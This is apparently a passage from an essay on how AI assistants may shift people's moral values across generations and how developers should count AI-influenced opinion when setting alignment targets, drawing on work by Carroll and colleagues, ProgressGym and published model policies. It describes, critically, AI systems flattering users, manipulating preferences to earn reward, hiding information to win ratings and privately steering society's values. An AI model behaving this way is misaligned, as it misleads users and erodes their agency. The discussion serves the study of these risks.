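- An assistant takes another man's side whenever he describes a quarrel with his family. Over two years he comes to believe that adults owe their parents and siblings nothing.
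- A company adjusts its model to take a firmer line against joining in when others bully someone online. In the next year, the share of its teenage users who think this is sometimes acceptable falls from 40% to 25%. A comparison with other companies' users suggests that it would have fallen to 37% anyway, so the AI-induced shift is 12 points.
- People who grew up with AI companions come to believe that AI systems have moral standing, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake.

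| Test | Sound argument | Flattery | Adjusted model | AI moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people direct the change? | Yes | Only partly | No | Only partly |
| Did they respond to reasons? | Yes | Mostly not | Depends on the conversations | Unclear |
| Would they endorse it later? | Probably | Quite possibly | Probably | Probably |
| Would they still listen to objections? | Probably | Less and less | Probably | Harder if they are attached |
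| Did they hear rival views? | If they asked | Rarely | Mostly from other people | Yes, from older people |
| Was there no party that profited? | None is obvious | No | None is obvious | No |

A shift caused by a sound argument is the strongest candidate for progress. It also largely avoids the debunking worry, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. But Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can't always tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

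If a million people accept the argument about pigs, the main evidence is still the argument, which anyone can examine. As in Condorcet's jury theorem, their agreement adds much only if they looked for flaws independently. If a thousand of them each had an independent 1% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is about 1 in 23,000.

The flattered man shows why endorsement is a weak test on its own. He likes his new outlook, chose to use the assistant and could stop tomorrow. But the assistant would have agreed with him just as warmly if he had been too hard on himself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) calls a related problem "value judgment distortion", which includes cases where users uncritically adopt an AI's confident moral verdicts. The company may also profit from the flattery if it keeps him using the assistant. Teng and colleagues worry about persuasive AI that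 puts profit before users' wellbeing.

Most people would welcome the teenagers' new view of bullying. Schools also teach pupils to be kind, but parents usually know about those lessons and can complain if they disagree, and other schools may teach differently. If the company told nobody about its change, people had no chance to contest it. A different adjustment might have made the same teenagers more tolerant of bullying.

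It would be much worse if the company had taught them that governments should leave AI companies alone. The company might be right, but it would profit from the belief, so the teenagers' agreement would deserve almost no weight.

### Growing up with AI companions

The belief that AI systems have moral standing is the hardest of the four to judge. Its supporters could compare it to the acceptance of homosexuality, since in both cases young people may know individuals whom their elders have only heard about. The comparison is imperfect because people disagree about whether AI systems can suffer. Nobody doubted that gay people could suffer, so getting to know them could show how the old rule hurt them.

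An AI companion trained on human writing and built to be likeable could seem to have feelings whether or not it had any. If so, young people's attachment to it is poor evidence that it has interests. The company that makes it might also profit from that attachment.

A similar argument applies to the older generation's doubts. They grew up with machines that plainly felt nothing, and many of them benefit from AI systems that work without pay, so they might have denied that AI has moral standing even if it did. Settling whether it does requires evidence about the systems themselves and an account of what makes something's interests matter morally, rather than a comparison of how many people in each generation believe it.

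Giving AI systems moral standing would be like giving it to Buchanan and Powell's sacred objects if the systems have no interests, but if they do, refusing to recognise those interests could be a serious wrong. Young people could reach either the right answer or the wrong one through the same process.

### When result and process disagree

Suppose the flattering assistant also talks to a woman whose husband insists that wives should obey. She doubts him, and the assistant agrees with her, as it agrees with everyone. She becomes confident that she is his equal. Huemer could count this as progress because of its result. It would be progress in Buchanan and Powell's "robust" sense only if she had used her moral capacities in reaching that view.

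Ammann accepts that caring about process has drawbacks. She imagines a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful, and says legitimacy would rule out pressing it unless the process somehow respected everyone's self-determination. Someone who judges only by results would press it, and could point out that people will die in wars while others wait for a legitimate change. Ammann thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse. Her caution is easiest to defend when nobody can be sure who will control the button or whether that person's idea of peace is good.

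People can also hear every side, reason carefully, remain free to reconsider and still reach a wrong moral view. Someone who thinks there is an independent moral truth would call this an honest mistake. On the purely procedural reading of Kitcher, people in an ideal conversation could not make such a mistake, but people in real conversations, which are never ideal, still could.

Judging a shift by its result requires an answer to the underlying moral question. When people disagree about that answer, it is more useful to judge the process that produced the shift, which doesn't require settling the question but also can't establish that the new view is correct.

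Someone who adopts a value because of AI can also find good reasons for it later. A girl might pick up her opposition to bullying from an assistant at thirteen, without thinking much about it. By twenty-five, she might have seen what bullying did to a colleague, heard people excuse it, and come to hold the same view for good reasons of her own. AI would still have caused the original shift, but her view would no longer depend on what the assistant had told her.

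## How should a collective target count people raised with AI?

Suppose that in 2045 a developer asks the public whether it is acceptable to make a talking AI copy of a dead relative who never gave permission. The developer will use the answer to help decide how readily its assistant helps people make such copies. Older adults are 40% of the public, and 40% of them approve. The middle age group is 35% of the public, and 55% approve. People raised with AI are the other 25%, and 80% approve. Researchers think AI caused 15 of those 80 percentage points, and that 65% of this group would have approved without it.

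The result depends on how the developer counts that group:

| Rule | Calculation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone equally | 0.40 × 40 + 0.35 × 55 + 0.25 × 80 | 55.25% |
| Follow the youngest group | 80 | 80% |
| Count only people who grew up before AI | (0.40 × 40 + 0.35 × 55) ÷ 0.75 | 47% |
| Remove the AI-induced part | 0.40 × 40 + 0.35 × 55 + 0.25 × 65 | 51.5% |

A similar choice arises when a single person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has learned that soothing her worries pleases her more than encouraging good habits, she may end up content with a diet that would have horrified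 her earlier self. The developer has to decide whether the assistant should follow her earlier preferences or her later ones.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers using a mathematical model in which a person scores outcomes with a "reward function" that can change over time and that the AI can influence. Every answer had a flaw. Some gave the AI a reason to influence people in ways they might not want, and others made it so cautious that it could often do nothing. The model describes one person rather than a population, but each rule in the table has a close counterpart in it.

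### Counting everyone's present views

The simplest rule gives each adult's current answer the same weight. The nearest existing practice is OpenAI's 2025 survey, which took people's views as they stood. The company consulted the public because it believed no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. Equal weighting suits that aim because nobody has to judge whose opinions are authentic.

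Its weakness is that the developer gets credit for its own influence. In the example, AI supplied 3.75 of the 55.25 points. Carroll and colleagues show how this credit can become an incentive to influence people. In their model, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, it loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and gains 100 each time after that, because by then he likes them. Converting him therefore produces a net gain from the third step.

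They also prove a more general result for a simple case in which preferences can change only once. If the changed person is easier to satisfy on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will always gain by changing them. A developer that only surveys the public isn't running such a system, but if it keeps the models the public approves of most, it will tend to keep those that have made people easier to please.

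AI can also affect the target through the way a developer measures opinion. OpenAI used an AI model to compare the public's rankings with OpenAI's rules, and acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted those rules. Such an error could affect the target even if AI had never changed anyone's mind.

### Following the youngest

A developer that accepts the argument for deferring to younger cohorts might build its target from the youngest group alone. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the equivalent is to judge everything by a person's final preferences. The argument for this is that people refine what they want over time and can look back on their earlier choices with more experience.

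If only people's final preferences count, an AI is not penalized for overriding their earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. They suggest that the usual method of training language models on people's ratings has a similar fault. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

Applied to a population, this rule gives the most weight to the people AI has influenced most. If AI shifts the views of the young by 15 points, the target also moves by 15 points, four times as far as it would if every adult counted equally. Because the rule ignores the other three quarters of adults, it also makes a divided public look almost united. Even someone who thinks the young are more likely to be right would need great confidence in them to justify ignoring everyone else.

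### Counting only people who grew up before AI

The developer could instead leave everyone raised with AI out of the target. This corresponds to judging everything by the person's initial preferences in Carroll and colleagues' model. The option is attractive because the developer gains nothing by shaping the young, whose answers can't affect the target.

The main objection to freezing the target is lock-in. If a developer had frozen its target in 1988, its assistants might still be arguing against same-sex marriage. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

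Serving people's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences will last. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant motivates him to become one. He finds he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps pushing him because it still serves his original ambition.

Also, by 2090 hardly anyone who grew up before AI will be alive. The developer would then have to consult old surveys, which are unlikely to contain a question about AI copies of the dead.

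AI will have influenced these people too, since many of them will have used assistants for over twenty years by 2045. If AI raised approval by 4 points in both older groups, the figure without AI would be 43% rather than 47%.

One compromise would be to count the young but give them less weight than others. Keswani and colleagues raise the same possibility for a single person whose preferences change, asking whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or an average. If each young person counts for half as much as anyone else, approval is 51.7%, and the majority disappears once the weight falls below 0.3. It would be hard to justify any particular weight between zero and one.

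### Removing the AI-induced part

The last rule in the table keeps the young at 25% of the public but replaces their answers with an estimate of what they would have said without AI. Carroll and colleagues call the version for individuals "natural shifts" and list Carroll's earlier work from 2022 among similar proposals. Unlike a frozen target, this one can change when young people's values change for reasons other than AI. It also gives the developer no credit for its own influence.

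This rule removes good influence along with bad. If an assistant changed young people's values by giving them a sound argument they had never heard, the developer would still have to subtract the change. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection, that a developer who follows the rule gives up on AI helping people to improve their values. A developer could try to remove only the influence that fails the tests of legitimate change, but people would disagree about how to apply those tests.

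The rule also depends on an uncertain estimate of the AI-induced part. If that part is 30 points rather than 15, approval falls from 51.5% to 47.75%. The majority disappears at 21 points. If researchers conclude that the true figure lies between 7 and 23 points, the corrected approval could be anywhere from 53.5% to 49.5%, so whoever chooses the estimate may also choose the result. A company that sells AI copies of the dead would have a reason to prefer a low estimate.

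It also isn't obvious what the researchers should estimate. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. That comparison is fairly clear for one user of one system, but for a generation it requires imagining a 2045 without AI, in which people would have had different jobs, lessons and perhaps friends.

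The developer could choose another baseline, such as a world in which assistants existed but always presented both sides. If 70% of the young would have approved in that world, the corrected figure is 52.75%. Using this baseline removes only the effect of the assistants' leaning. Other effects of living with AI are accepted as ordinary social change, like the effects of cars or television.

*Constructive Alignment* casts doubt on whether either baseline would reveal people's real preferences. It reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering a question. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. What young people would have said without AI would therefore also depend on how they were asked.

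Because of these problems, the corrected figure works better as a check than as a target. If every plausible estimate still shows a majority, the developer can be fairly confident that AI's influence did not create it. Otherwise, the developer shouldn't claim that the public has settled the question. In the example, all the rules except following the youngest give between 47% and 55.25%, so the public is divided under any of them. An assistant could explain the disagreement to someone who asks, instead of enforcing the view of whichever side is slightly ahead.

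Carroll and colleagues propose a different way to avoid choosing a baseline. Under their rule, an AI may influence a person only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences that person might come to have. This would permit a language tutor, for instance, if the student would be glad of the lessons however their tastes developed. But on a contested moral question, somebody will usually object. For example, one sister may want a copy of a dead relative that another would find unbearable. In such cases, the rule may permit the AI only to do nothing.

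### Equal standing

A woman of 22 who was raised with AI could object that discounting her views at all is unfair. In an election her vote counts as much as anyone's, however she formed her opinions. Television and Sunday school shaped much of what her grandmother believes, and nobody proposes to discount those views. The idea that some people's opinions aren't really their own has also been used to justify denying people the vote. Opponents of women's suffrage argued that wives would vote as their husbands told them.

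A defender of the discount can reply that it discounts evidence, not people. A judge can treat ten witnesses who read the same newspaper report as one source without thinking less of them. The discount would also apply to the grandmother's generation if most of its members took their view from a single source.

This reply works when the developer wants to know what is morally right. But a target also determines what an assistant will do for people, which makes it more like a vote. If the developer removes 30 points, the young woman's side loses because of what somebody thinks her generation would have said without AI. And nobody knows which young people approve because of AI. A judge can at least question each witness, but the developer would make the same correction even if the young woman had formed her view after her father died.

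A better defence of the discount is that it restrains the developer. On a principle like Bernard Williams's, a developer can't claim a mandate from opinions it produced, so it should remove only the influence of its own assistants. If they caused 6 of the 15 points, approval is 53.75%. Everything else that shaped the young counts in full, as television's influence on their grandparents does. The drawback is that researchers would have to separate one company's influence from everyone else's.

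Leaving young people out altogether is much harder to defend, because it denies them any say over a technology they will live with longer than anyone else. A developer can meet both concerns fairly well by giving everyone an equal say in what its assistant does and not citing young people's agreement as proof that the assistant is right.

### Developers' own limits on influence

Changing the weights deals with AI's influence only after it has happened. Developers can also try to influence people less, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on this.

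In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* set out the aim for models to understand human values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By default, models should approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one because of what it thinks they would like to hear.

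Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from the Spec. A user who has said they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. In another example, close to Alice's case, a user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later wants a chocolate dessert. The model should ask whether they mean to make an exception, and place the order if they do. OpenAI thus gives priority to what the user wants now, but has the model raise their earlier request first.

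The passage most relevant to a whole generation's values is OpenAI's warning, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". A model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

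This leaves room for changing people's minds with reasons. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, had a blunter default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which Mowshowitz lists among its guidelines in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The limits on what other people may do with the models are firmer. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI promised not to allow their use for large-scale manipulation or undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left these "red line" principles unchanged.

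In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue and less on rules. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. One reason it gives is that a model that nudges everyone it talks to could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

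These policies could weaken the feedback loop by reducing either the model's lean or the strength of its pull on each cohort. In the worked example, a lean of 5 points and a pull of 0.8 left views 20 points from where they would otherwise have settled. Halving the lean would reduce that shift to 10 points, and lowering the pull to 0.5 would reduce it to 5. Encouraging people to think for themselves could therefore achieve more than making an assistant's opinions somewhat more balanced.

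The policies may also help with personal assistants that hold their users back. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which a model comparing job offers may consider that the user once wanted predictable hours, provided it states this assumption and lets the user correct it. A user whose priorities have changed could then notice that the assistant is working from old ones.

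But a written policy describes what a company intends. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A rule against having an agenda also does little about a leaning the developer hasn't noticed, and experiments have found that AI can shift opinions without being told to persuade. Outside researchers would need to measure whether users' views move less.

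### Several models, comparison groups and delay

If people used several models with different leanings, the biases might cancel out, but competition between models is much safer when each developer surveys the whole public rather than only its own users. Suppose half of each cohort uses a model that leans 5 points up and half uses one that leans 5 points down, both with a pull of 0.8. If each developer surveys only its own users, the two groups drift apart until one is at 70 and the other at 30. If both survey the whole public, the groups stay at 54 and 46.

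Using several models does not protect against a bias they all share, and they are likely to share one if companies train them on similar text and ratings. The models also have to be actually independent, because ten assistants built on one company's model would all have that model's bias.

Comparison groups would help the developer detect the loop, though they would not weaken it. These groups consist of people with little exposure to AI, whose views suggest how other people's might have developed without it. In the opening example, a developer might find that 65% of young people who rarely use AI approve of copying the dead, compared with 80% of the others, and attribute the 15-point gap to AI. But if most of those who rarely use AI come from strict religious families, and their group's approval would have been 10 points lower anyway, AI caused only 5 points of the gap. The corrected approval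 would then be 54% rather than 51.5%.

It would also be wrong to keep children away from useful technology just to preserve a baseline for comparison. A randomised trial of different assistants could avoid this if one of them helped with homework but declined to give moral opinions. But the trial would miss any effect AI has on moral views other than through the opinions it states.

A developer could also wait before letting new values into its target, which would filter out some passing fashions and noise. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to a person's choices in different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Trained AI models had error rates 5 to 16% higher for the people with the least steady answers than for those with the steadiest. Asking the same people again after a few years would give a better idea of which views had settled.

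A delay would slow the effect of a recurring bias, as counting older cohorts would, but it would not change where views end up. A view might also last only because assistants kept reinforcing it. The delay would be more useful if the developer used it to check whether people kept the view after switching to a different assistant, or whether the view spread to people who seldom use AI.

If the new view is right, waiting means that assistants will keep serving the old one. For a related reason, Tomašev and colleagues favour alignment that adapts over time. A reasonable compromise is to accept uncontested factual corrections at once and wait longer on moral questions where the developer profits from the answer.

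### Learning the direction of change from history

A more ambitious idea is to teach AI how moral views have improved in the past, so that it doesn't preserve present mistakes or simply follow the latest cohort. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this "progress alignment" and provide tools for researchers to test it.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They then further trained copies of two existing language models, one smaller and one larger, on each century's text. This produced 18 models to stand in for people from the 13th century to the 21st. To compare the models' values, they wrote about 5,100 questions and reduced each model's answers to 19 scores, such as how much importance it gave to keeping promises, avoiding harm or respecting authority.

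An AI system faces three tests. In the first, it sees answers from successive centuries and has to keep up with them. In the second, it has to predict the values of later centuries. The third simulates the feedback loop. The AI learns from simulated people, the researchers train the simulated people on the AI's output, and the score depends on the values the simulated people end up with.

The last two tests score progress by closeness to later centuries. The formula adds up one term for each century, and each term uses the AI's best match with that century or any later one. An AI that matches the 21st century perfectly gets full marks in all nine terms, while one that matches the 13th gets full marks in only one. The scoring therefore counts later values as better, which the drift objection disputes. It also doesn't measure how people's values changed, so an AI could do well on the third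 test by indoctrinating the simulated people with modern values.

The historical record is narrow too. Nearly all the documents are in English. Legal texts make up about two thirds of the collection, judging by their number and average length, and are its only source after 2011. People who could not write or get into print are barely represented, although they included many of those the old rules harmed. Because the language models had already learned from modern text, the stand-in for the 13th century may also be more modern than it should be.

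Qiu and colleagues also introduced methods that extrapolate from past changes in preferences. Extrapolation would speed up the loop if it were used on a population that AI is already influencing. In the worked example, suppose the developer moves each new model ahead of the latest cohort by as much as that cohort differed from the one before, and still adds the 5-point bias. The third cohort would reach 67.4 instead of 59.8, and the fourth would overshoot the eventual level of 70, because the developer would have mistaken its own influence for a historical trend. Qiu later worked on *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which addresses this kind of danger.

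An AI that acted privately on its forecast of moral progress would also conflict with OpenAI's warning about deciding for future society. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Researchers could still use such forecasts openly to suggest which present practices are worth reexamining.

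History may be more useful for studying how people changed their minds than for predicting what they will come to believe. Many people reconsidered same-sex marriage, for example, after learning that someone they knew was gay. A developer that took this seriously would make sure its assistant could tell users how people have felt about AI copies of their dead relatives, including those who regretted making one, and let users decide for themselves.
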